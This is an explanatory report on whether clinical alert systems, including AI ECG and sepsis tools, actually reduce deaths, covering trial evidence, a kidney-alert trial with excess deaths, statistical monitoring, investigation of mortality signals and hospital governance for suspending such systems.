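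That is a fall of 17%, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. If the groups were equal in size, about 287 patients died in one and 343 in the other. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 25, so the gap of 56 is probably real. The true effect could still be much smaller.

Most of the reduction was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose risk of death fell by 31% (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%). An effective alert should make a difference in this group, and the researchers had planned the analysis in advance. HCPLive (2024) reported that these patients also received more intensive care, which could plausibly explain the fall. It also reported cardiac death rates in this group of 0.2% with the alerts and 2.4% without. A fall of more than 90% is hard to believe, and its confidence interval is wide enough to suggest that the alert group had only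 one or two such deaths.

The cardiologist Eric Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 previously published randomised trials of medical AI had aimed mainly to reduce deaths. The doctors in this trial necessarily knew which patients had alerts. The trial also took place at only two hospitals, both in Taiwan, so it needs repeating elsewhere.

Randomisation protects a comparison only if analysts keep patients in the groups they were assigned to. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial by Hill and colleagues in six English primary care clinics, in which an algorithm chose people to test for an irregular heartbeat. Among all high-risk people, doctors diagnosed a rhythm disorder in 5.6% of the algorithm group and 4.9% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those in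 the algorithm group who came for the test, the rate was 9.4%. Comparing that rate with the control group's makes the algorithm look almost twice as good as usual care, but people who come for a test may differ from those who stay away. Patients with confirmed alerts may likewise differ from the rest.

### Newer trials with patient outcomes

Deaths did not fall significantly in a 2025 trial of another AI system for ECGs. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested software that detects signs of a weakly pumping heart in hospital inpatients. Deaths, a secondary outcome, were 4.3% with the software and 4.5% without it, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). A hazard ratio compares the rates at which patients in the two groups die, and 1 means no difference. The lower end of the interval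 corresponds to a 16% reduction, just short of the 17% that Lin and colleagues found.

One possible reason is that the software did not lead doctors to order more echocardiograms, the heart ultrasounds that usually come next. In the group with the software, 17.1% of patients had one, compared with 17.3% in the other group. Among patients the software rated as high-risk, neither deaths nor echocardiogram use differed significantly between the groups.

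There is still little randomised evidence on sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covers 11 studies, only three of which measured what happened after clinicians received alerts. The only randomised one of the three took place at a single centre in Thailand, where 68% of patients with alerts got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of the others. The review reports better patient outcomes in two of the three studies. Those are evidently the non-randomised evaluations of COMPOSER and TREWS, so the Thai trial showed faster treatment but apparently no significant improvement in outcomes.

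The 2026 review of decision support in internal medicine includes no randomised trial other than Lin's that reports a mortality benefit as its main result. The newer evidence makes it harder to assume that an accurate alert will save lives, and gives hospitals a reason to check early whether alerts change how doctors treat patients.

### The kidney-injury alert trial

The strongest warning about accurate alerts comes from a trial that did not involve AI. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss because it causes no symptoms. The alert appeared when a patient's creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rose by a set amount. That rise is the standard definition of the illness, so the alert was almost always correct by that definition.

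The trial randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island between March 2018 and December 2019. Each time doctors opened the record of a patient in the alert group, they saw a pop-up with a link to order tests. For the control group, the computer logged the alerts without showing them to doctors. The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days.

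| | Alerts | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, all six hospitals | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Main outcome, two non-teaching hospitals | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98) |
| Deaths, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the group with alerts and 33 in the group without, which was almost the same size. At the four teaching hospitals, the risk of death was slightly lower with alerts, but the difference was not statistically significant (relative risk 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.06).

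Nobody knows how the alerts could have caused these deaths. Across all six hospitals, patients with alerts were more likely to get intravenous fluids (38.4% compared with 34.8%), which can harm some patients. The pop-up's list of suggested orders did not include fluids, however, and changes in care did not appear to explain the outcomes. Wilson told Medical Xpress, in *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), that the team had no single clear explanation and wondered whether doctors were giving too much fluid or getting distracted.

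Kidney alerts also show how much a study's design can affect its result. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three randomised trials before that paper suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in mortality, though kidney injury worsened in fewer patients with alerts. Patients with alerts also had more dialysis, which could mean that doctors treated kidney failure they would otherwise have missed or that they gave some patients unnecessary dialysis.

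### How far to trust the deaths at the two hospitals

A harmful effect in two of six hospitals could be a chance finding. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, and they added a formal test for differences before alerts began at the two where deaths were later higher. That test gave a p-value of 0.05 for deaths, which is weak evidence of a difference. They grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. The difference between those groups had a p-value of 0.001, but hospitals can differ in many ways, so someone looking for an explanation can usually find a characteristic that fits.

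There are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups. A Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the p-value for deaths from 0.001 to about 0.03, and the p-value for the main outcome from 0.006 to about 0.19. So the excess deaths remain worrying even after a severe correction, but the evidence of broader harm is weaker. The correction also does not account for the fact that the researchers could have focused on dialysis or worsening kidney injury instead of deaths.

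Earlier evidence is inconclusive. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes a previous trial by Wilson's team, with 2,393 patients at one hospital. The odds of death were 1.16 times as high with alerts as without them, but the confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.68 is compatible with either a moderate benefit or a large harm. The trial took place at a teaching hospital, so it provides little evidence about non-teaching hospitals.

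A non-teaching hospital that introduces such alerts should count deaths, although it would be wrong to conclude that the alerts kill patients at non-teaching hospitals in general. If the 8.6% death rate at the two hospitals was the expected rate without alerts, a CUSUM with R = 2 and a limit of 4.5 would have signalled after about 175 patients with alerts.

An outside board reviewed the trial's safety data four times but did not analyze the hospitals separately. The two hospitals with excess deaths had only 13% of the patients, so combining them with the other 87% hid the harm. A board overseeing an AI trial should see deaths for each site, with limits adjusted for the additional comparisons.

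### Keeping a randomised group after launch

A hospital system can keep withholding alerts for a small random group of patients after launch. Comparing their outcomes with those of other patients would show whether the alerts still save lives after a software update or staffing change, and would separate the alerts' effect from any general trend. The group without alerts would also provide accuracy figures that aren't distorted by care the alerts prompted.

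The number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, using one test at the 5% level, is approximately:

N = 7.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − f) × d²]

Here p is the death rate without alerts, d is the change in that rate, and f is the share of patients from whom the computer withholds alerts. At Kaiser's hospitals, about 12,300 patients a year reached the threshold. Without the programme, 20.4% of them died, and the programme lowered that rate by an estimated 3.8 percentage points.

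| Share without alerts | Patients needed | Time at Kaiser's volume | Deaths from withholding, if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89,000 | 7 years | 34 |
| 10% | 9,800 | 10 months | 37 |
| 50% | 3,500 | 3 to 4 months | 67 |

Withholding the system from 1% of patients instead of 10% saves almost no lives, because the comparison has to run much longer. If the true benefit were half as large, each option would need four times as many patients. Checking the results repeatedly would require a stricter statistical threshold, and therefore even more patients.

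A single hospital could not run this test using deaths as the outcome. If alerts save six lives a year among the example hospital's 500 sepsis patients, a test that withholds alerts from 10% of them would take about 190 years to show the effect. The hospital could instead compare how long patients wait for antibiotics. If 45% of patients without alerts and 30% of those with alerts wait more than three hours, the test would need about 960 patients, or two years of admissions. Withholding alerts from half of the patients would shorten that to about eight months.

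### The ethical case for and against

The 37 deaths in the table are the strongest objection to a continuing comparison. They would occur among patients who never agreed to go without alerts, at hospitals that already had reason to think the alerts worked. Withholding alerts may also become more dangerous as clinicians come to depend on the system, as Ansari and colleagues point out. The comparison would then measure the harm of removing alerts from staff who expect them, and overstate how much better off patients are than before the system existed.

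However, hospitals adopt alerts for all patients on weaker evidence than they would accept for a drug. If Kaiser's programme had raised mortality by 3.8 points instead of lowering it, giving alerts to everyone would have caused about 370 additional deaths in ten months. A chart might have shown the rise, but the hospitals could have attributed it to sicker patients and left the alerts on. Wilson told Medical Xpress that most institutions would not systematically test such alerts.

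Two ethics boards judged the Yale trial to be of minimal risk and let the researchers enrol patients without consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. Asking for consent would also have meant telling patients in the control group about their kidney injury, which would have defeated the purpose of withholding the alert. If the excess deaths at the non-teaching hospitals were real, the boards underestimated the risk, and the patients in danger were the ones who got the alert.

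Withholding alerts is easiest to justify while a system is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Escobar's team had neither the technical means nor the organisation's approval to randomise patients, but Kaiser could not have started the system at all 19 hospitals at once anyway. When a shortage of staff or equipment means some patients must wait, choosing them at random withholds no alert that the hospital could otherwise have provided.

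Once a good trial has shown that the alerts save lives, a hospital should not keep withholding them from patients at high risk. It could still randomise patients just above and below the alert threshold, for whom the benefit is least certain, or compare an updated version with the old one so that every patient has a working system. Either comparison should have an independent board, a stopping limit, and a public notice telling patients that it is under way.

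## Investigating a mortality signal

Most hospitals have no randomised group for comparison when a control chart signals. They know only that more patients have died than the risk model predicted. Suppose the chart at the example hospital signals because deaths among its 500 sepsis patients are running at 130 a year instead of 100. The AI system could be causing the extra deaths, but so could a change in coding, a hard winter, a shortage of nurses or chance. The hospital has to decide what to investigate first and whether to leave the system on in the meantime.

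### Data first, individuals last

Lilford, Mohammed and colleagues (2004), in *Use and misuse of process and outcome data in managing performance*, warned that people who monitor hospitals often read too much into death rates, and that stigma and arbitrary sanctions can follow. Later researchers credit this paper with an order of inquiry called the pyramid model of investigation. It has five levels, and the investigator starts at the base:

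1. Data: whether the hospital recorded the deaths and diagnoses correctly.
2. Patients: whether they were sicker in ways the risk model does not capture.
3. Resources: whether there were enough staff, beds and equipment.
4. Process of care: whether patients got the right treatment in time.
5. Individuals: whether a particular clinician was at fault.

The order runs from the most likely explanation to the least likely. Mohammed and Stevens (2007) argue in *Performance monitoring in Australia and England* that the vast majority of unusual results come from the two lowest levels. They describe a common mistake, the casemix adjustment fallacy, in which an analyst adjusts for chance and recorded differences between patients, then blames the quality of care for whatever remains, even though the remainder also contains recording errors and any patient differences the model leaves out. Correcting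 records also usually takes little effort, while a search for bad clinicians frightens the staff whose help the hospital needs.

*The UK Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcome (OHCAO) project* found that British ambulance services identified cardiac arrests in five different ways, each of which may pick out slightly different patients with different chances of survival. Comparing the services' survival rates would therefore partly measure differences in how they identify cases.

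At the second level, for example, a family doctor's death rate may be high because many of the doctor's patients live in care homes. In *An investigation into general practitioners associated with high patient mortality*, Mohammed, Rathbone and colleagues (2004) found this a credible explanation for two doctors whose figures had stood out during the Shipman inquiry.

The Australian state of Queensland built the pyramid into its monitoring after a scandal at Bundaberg Hospital. Duckett, Coory and Sketcher-Baker (2007), in *Identifying variations in quality of care in Queensland hospitals*, report that the first investigations found many coding problems, which frustrated hospitals and clinicians. Mohammed and Stevens reply that a signal caused by a coding error is not a false alarm, because the hospital has found a real fault that it can fix. They are right about the records, but a hospital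 deciding whether to switch off an AI system also needs to know whether patients were harmed.

### Observed and expected deaths in Shropshire

The Shropshire trust whose HSMR rose from 99 to 118 while its deaths held steady illustrates the first step. Mohammed and Stevens found that most of the rise, between 2008–09 and 2009–10, occurred at one of its two hospitals, the Princess Royal in Telford, where the ratio went from 105 to 130.

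On the monthly charts, observed deaths at Telford were fairly stable, but expected deaths stayed below their average for ten months in a row (seven counted as unusual). If observed deaths had not changed, a rise in the mortality ratio from 105 to 130 would mean that expected deaths had fallen by about 19%.

That left two explanations. Telford's patients might have been healthier, in which case a steady number of deaths would be worrying, or the coders might have recorded fewer of the patients' illnesses. The patients' average age and the share who came as emergencies had barely changed, and their stays were getting longer, which would be unexpected if they were healthier. The average number of additional diagnoses per patient had also dropped. Mohammed and Stevens concluded that shallower coding accounted for some of the rise, though they could not say how much.

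Expected deaths also fell at the trust's other hospital, in Shrewsbury, but shallower coding cannot be the reason there, because its coders were recording more illness. At the time of the study, the trust's review of patients' notes had found no significant concerns about care.

A hospital that stops using AI software to suggest diagnosis codes could see the same illusion, because its expected deaths may drop back to their earlier level.

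### A coding check that covered only the dead

A hospital can get the first step wrong by checking too few patients. University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire received a mortality alert about heart failure after 107 patients died in 2013–14, when 81.42 deaths were expected (a ratio of 131). In *A hundred heart failure deaths*, Tran, McDonald and colleagues read the notes of 86 of these patients and found that 30 had been admitted mainly for something else, such as pneumonia. They recalculated the ratio as 68.8, which would make the hospital far better than average.

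This figure appears to be 56 deaths divided by the original 81.42. If so, it leaves out the 21 deaths that nobody reviewed. It also removes miscoded patients who died but keeps those who survived, whose risks still count towards the expected deaths. If coders had made the same mistake equally often with survivors, and those patients had similar risks, expected deaths would fall in proportion and the ratio would return to about 131. The true ratio is probably between the two, and the team would have needed to review a sample of survivors' notes to find it.

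There were problems with care as well as coding. In a wider sample of 100 heart-failure deaths from 2010 to 2016, only 28% of the patients had been on a cardiology ward. An order not to attempt resuscitation would have been appropriate for 91% but was in place for 74%, and staff had tried to resuscitate some of the patients without one. An investigator who accepted the coding explanation and stopped at the base of the pyramid would have missed these problems.

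### The same order for an AI system

None of these researchers wrote about AI, so the table below is an untested adaptation of their pyramid. It puts the AI system at the fourth level because the system affects how clinicians treat patients.

| Level | What to check |
|---|---|
| Records and coding | Observed and expected deaths separately; missing deaths; new coding rules; whether the system itself suggests codes |
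| Patients | Age, first vital signs and source of admission; a local epidemic; a new or closed service nearby |
| Staffing and workflow | Nurse numbers, waiting times, who receives alerts and whether anyone is free to respond |
| The AI system | Version history, inputs, thresholds, alerts sent, alerts opened and overridden |
| Individuals | Whether one clinician or team responds very differently from the rest |

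The order shows where to spend the most effort, but some checks at the fourth level take only an hour and should happen on the first day. Investigators should read the version history and copy the system's logs before the software overwrites them. A signal soon after an update gives more reason to suspect the system than a signal in a year when the system did not change.

The hospital can also replay old cases through the software. Suppose the developer updated the sepsis system in March. The hospital takes 100 sepsis patients from January, 80 of whom set off an alert at the time, and runs their stored data through the old and new versions. If the new version catches only 60, the update has made the system worse at detecting sepsis.

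If both versions catch 80, but the system caught only 60 of 100 sepsis patients in April, the cause lies in April's patients or in the data that reached the system. For example, the laboratory might have switched its lactate units from mg/dL to mmol/L, so that a dangerous level of 36 arrives as 4. If the system still caught 80 in April, the investigator should check what happened to the alerts. They may have gone to a screen that nobody watches, or doctors may have started to dismiss them.

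A replay needs each patient's data as it stood when the system made its prediction. The finished record includes later test results and treatments, which would make both versions look more accurate than they were. A replay also cannot show what doctors would have done with a different alert, so it can reveal a fault but cannot establish that the fault caused any deaths.

### How far to trust case-note review

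At the fourth level, an investigator usually asks clinicians to read the notes of patients who died. In Hogan and colleagues' study of 3,400 deaths, two doctors independently judged 486 of the cases. Their agreement on which deaths were avoidable had a kappa of 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for complete agreement.

A kappa of 0.45 is lower than it may sound when avoidable deaths are rare. If each doctor judges a share p of deaths avoidable, the chance that the second agrees when the first calls a death avoidable is:

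p + κ(1 − p) = 0.036 + 0.45 × 0.964 ≈ 0.47

So the second doctor would disagree with more than half of the first one's judgements that a death was avoidable. The reviewers were experienced doctors who had a day's training and used a structured form. Hogan and colleagues say that high reliability takes five or more reviewers for each record, which they could not afford. A standard formula for averaging several judgements gives a similar answer, with reliability rising from 0.45 for one reviewer to about 0.80 for five.

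Reviewers should not rely on one doctor's reading of the case notes to decide whether an AI system caused a death. Such a reading is more useful for finding out what happened, such as whether an antibiotic was given four hours late. Reviewers also need the system's log, because the notes won't show that an alert failed to appear.

The standard for judging deaths can also change. The share of deaths that reviewers called avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13, and the researchers suspect that a reworded question, sicker patients and a growing reluctance to criticise colleagues all contributed. To allow for such changes, a hospital can give the same reviewers a mix of deaths from before and after the signal, with the dates hidden as far as possible. It should not compare this year's review with an old one.

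Reviewers should have had no part in the patient's care. At Coventry, the consultant in charge of the patient used to grade each death first. When others reviewed the cases again, they downgraded 6% of those with the top grade. The hospital has since given the first review to a consultant who was not involved in the patient's care.

### What English hospitals found

The largest body of evidence on such investigations comes from the surveillance system at Imperial College London. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 mortality alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. Imperial sent 654 of them to hospitals. Sepsis was the most common subject. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates English hospitals, received a copy of every alert, including those Imperial withheld from the hospital.

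The researchers then read the CQC's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The CQC had asked for an investigation in 154 cases, and hospitals had reported these findings:

| Finding | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Problems with care only | 51 (33%) |
| Problems with care and coding | 55 (36%) |
| Problems with coding only | 22 (14%) |
| Unusual patients | 3 (2%) |
| Nothing to improve | 17 (11%) |
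| No review, or no stated cause | 6 (4%) |

Of the investigations, 69% found problems with care and 50% found problems with coding. The 69% does not necessarily contradict the claim that most explanations lie at the base of the pyramid, because a problem with care may not be the reason for the signal. Hospitals thought that failings might have affected outcomes in only 38 cases (25%). The failings they listed include poor fluid monitoring and slow review by a consultant, which can occur on any busy ward, and the staff who looked for them knew about the alert. Hogan and colleagues found at least one avoidable death in every hospital they sampled. Without similar reviews at hospitals that had no alert, nobody can say how much the 69% exceeds the usual level.

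When a hospital had two or more alerts about the same condition within a year, it was less likely to report problems with care (52% compared with 75%). If repeated alerts meant a lasting fault, we would expect the opposite. Some hospitals may have patients who are always sicker than the model accounts for, which would cause repeated alerts without any fault in care. Hospitals may also investigate less thoroughly the second time. There were only 27 repeat cases, so the difference could shrink with more data.

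The median time from the chart crossing its limit to the letter was 15 weeks, and the CQC then took a median of 23 more weeks to close the case. An AI system causing 30 extra deaths a year would cause about nine before the letter arrived and another 13 before the case closed. Queensland Health's *Variable life adjusted display and other national patient safety indicators guideline* (2024) gives hospitals 30 days to respond to the most serious signals and recommends involving at least a clinician and a clinical coder. It also lets a state committee excuse a hospital from reviewing repeat signals for a year if a shortage of resources was the sole cause of the first. A hospital with an AI system should not accept that exemption, because a fault in the system could cause the next signal.

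### Why deaths fall after a signal

In a separate study, Cecil and colleagues examined mortality before and after 172 of the alerts. They estimated that the risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after the chart signalled. A hospital might conclude that investigations save a great many lives, but most of the fall came too early for that. These ratios come from dividing the study's average observed deaths by its average expected deaths:

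| Time | Observed ÷ expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 months before the end of the signal month | 1.30 |
| 7 to 9 months before | 1.40 |
| 4 to 6 months before | 1.55 |
| Last 3 months, ending with the signal | 1.89 |
| First 3 months after | 1.29 |
| 4 to 6 months after | 1.22 |
| 7 to 9 months after | 1.21 |
| 10 to 12 months after | 1.14 |

The fall from 1.89 to 1.14 is 40%. The 61% figure is larger because the researchers compared mortality with what it would have been if it had kept rising by 5% a month. When they allowed no time for hospitals to respond, they estimated an immediate fall of 38%, which leaves 62% of the risk. Nine more months of projected growth at 5% would reduce that to 0.62 ÷ 1.05⁹, or 40%, close to the 39% that remains after a fall of 61%. The projected growth can therefore explain nearly all of the difference between the 38% and 61% estimates, without any further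 improvement in care.

About four-fifths of the fall from 1.89 to 1.14 happened in the first three months, before the letters went out. Some hospitals were watching their own figures and may have acted early. The other likely reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

If 1,000 groups of patients each have six expected deaths a quarter and their care doesn't change, about 20 groups will have 12 or more deaths in a given quarter by chance, averaging nearly 13. Those 20 groups will average about six deaths the next quarter, so a letter sent to them in between would appear to have halved deaths even though care had stayed the same.

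Regression to the mean could explain more than a fifth of the fall, even though chance alone may have set off only about a fifth of the signals, because it also affects hospitals with a real problem. A group whose true ratio is 1.3 is most likely to cross the limit during an unlucky run, when its ratio looks like 1.9, and it then goes back to 1.3. The average group did almost exactly this, returning to its level of a year earlier. Lining up the charts on the month they signalled also makes the preceding months look like a steady climb, because a chart has to rise to signal.

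The ratio's later, slower decline from 1.29 is better evidence that investigations help, though the study left out repeat alerts, which tend to come from groups whose mortality has stayed high. Corrections to coding do not explain the fall, since the researchers found that they raised the ratio by 1% to 5%.

A hospital that switches off an AI system after a signal will therefore probably see fewer deaths in the next quarter even if the system was harmless, so the drop doesn't prove that the system caused harm. A drop after a software fix doesn't prove that the fix worked either, unless similar patients at hospitals without the fix did worse.

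### Mid Staffordshire and the rules since

The best-known English investigation, of Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, began partly because of mortality alerts. Cecil and colleagues describe Imperial's alert system, then new, as critical in triggering the first investigation there. The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, found severe failings in emergency care. Two more expert reports preceded an inquiry for the Department of Health (Jarman, Aylin and Bottle, 2010, *A plea for reason*). A full public inquiry under Robert Francis, which reported in February 2013, recommended that every hospital trust have real-time information on deaths, safety and the quality of care.

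Lilford and Pronovost objected that death rates are too poor a measure of care to trigger a public inquiry. Jarman and his colleagues, who worked at the Imperial unit that sent the alerts, disagreed. Stafford shows that a signal can lead investigators to a hospital with terrible care. But the unit's alerts eventually reached 143 trusts, and one success does not show how well they separate bad hospitals from the rest. A signal is a good enough reason to send inspectors, who can find out whether anything warrants an inquiry.

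Lalani and Hogan (2021), in their narrative account of what drove England's policy on learning from deaths, report that families had raised concerns about Mid Staffordshire and that the trust had been reluctant to listen. They also describe how published mortality ratios led hospital boards to spend time on coding, which drew attention away from poor care. The first step of the pyramid can similarly become an excuse for not examining care, so it needs a deadline.

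Since September 2017, acute, community and mental health trusts in England have needed their own policy for reviewing deaths. The national framework requires boards to publish what they learn and give bereaved families a chance to raise concerns, and it recommends a standard form of case-note review. NHS England also publishes the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) and has a signal system for maternity care. None of this shows which AI system was in use for the patients who died, so a hospital has to keep that record itself.

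### When to suspend a system

Long before an investigation ends, the hospital may have to decide whether to switch off the AI system. Patients may die if the hospital leaves a harmful system on or switches off a useful one. Duckett and colleagues faced a similar choice when they set Queensland's limits, and after Bundaberg they accepted more false signals so that they would miss fewer real ones.

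Suppose the example hospital's sepsis system either causes 30 deaths a year, prevents six, or makes no difference. Leaving it on for a month causes 2.5 deaths if it is harmful, while suspending it for a month leads to 0.5 deaths it would have prevented if it is useful. Suspension therefore results in fewer expected deaths whenever harm is more than a fifth as likely as benefit. With a 10% chance of harm and a 40% chance of benefit, leaving the system on leads to an expected 0.25 deaths a month, compared with 0.20 if it is suspended.

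But the figure of 30 is probably too high, because it comes from the unlucky months that set off the signal. In the English data, the excess over expected deaths fell by about two-thirds in the next quarter, from 89% to 29%. If the true harm is nearer ten deaths a year, suspension is the better choice only when harm is at least three-fifths as likely as benefit. With a 10% chance of harm and a 40% chance of benefit, harm is only a quarter as likely, so the hospital should now leave the system on while it makes the quick checks.

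Those checks can change the estimated probability of harm within days. A recent update, a failed replay or a sudden change in the number of alerts makes it much more likely that the system is causing harm, and the hospital should act at once. If the system is stable and the hospital's expected deaths have fallen, there is little reason to suspend it.

The estimate of the system's benefit should also rest on evidence. Few AI devices have been tested in trials that measured patient outcomes, and if a hospital cannot cite any evidence that its system saves lives, it loses little by suspending it. It also loses little by suspending a system that advises doctors to withhold treatment, since patients would return to ordinary care. It loses more if staff have come to depend on the system. For example, if nurses no longer screen for sepsis themselves, the hospital has to restart that screening before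 it turns off the alerts.

The hospital usually has options between leaving the system fully running and shutting it off. It can go back to the previous version, or suspend the system only on the wards where deaths rose. It can also hide the alerts while the system keeps scoring patients in the background, which preserves evidence for the investigation.

### Who decides, and who holds the data

In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, said hospitals should settle the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce an AI device, according to Health Data Management. The article separates three decisions: overriding the system for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back.

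The first should belong to any clinician at the bedside. The second needs a named senior doctor whom staff can reach at night and who can act without the developer's permission. Queensland's guideline offers a model, in which an officer such as the executive director of medical services approves each investigation and answers to the chief executive. The person who chose the system, or whose budget depends on it, should not make this decision alone.

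Restarting the system is less urgent than suspending it, so that decision can wait for a committee. When the system is suspended, the committee should write down what would justify restarting it, such as a repaired input and a successful replay. Otherwise people may mistake the ordinary fall in deaths that follows a signal for evidence that the problem has gone away.

The hospital should keep its own record of every score, including the inputs used, the software version, the threshold, and when anyone opened or dismissed the alert. If only the developer has these records, the investigation depends on a company with a stake in the result. The contract should also give the hospital access to old software versions so that it can replay past cases. When the chart signals, someone outside the department that uses the system should also be notified, just as the CQC received even the mortality alerts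 that Imperial did not send to hospitals.
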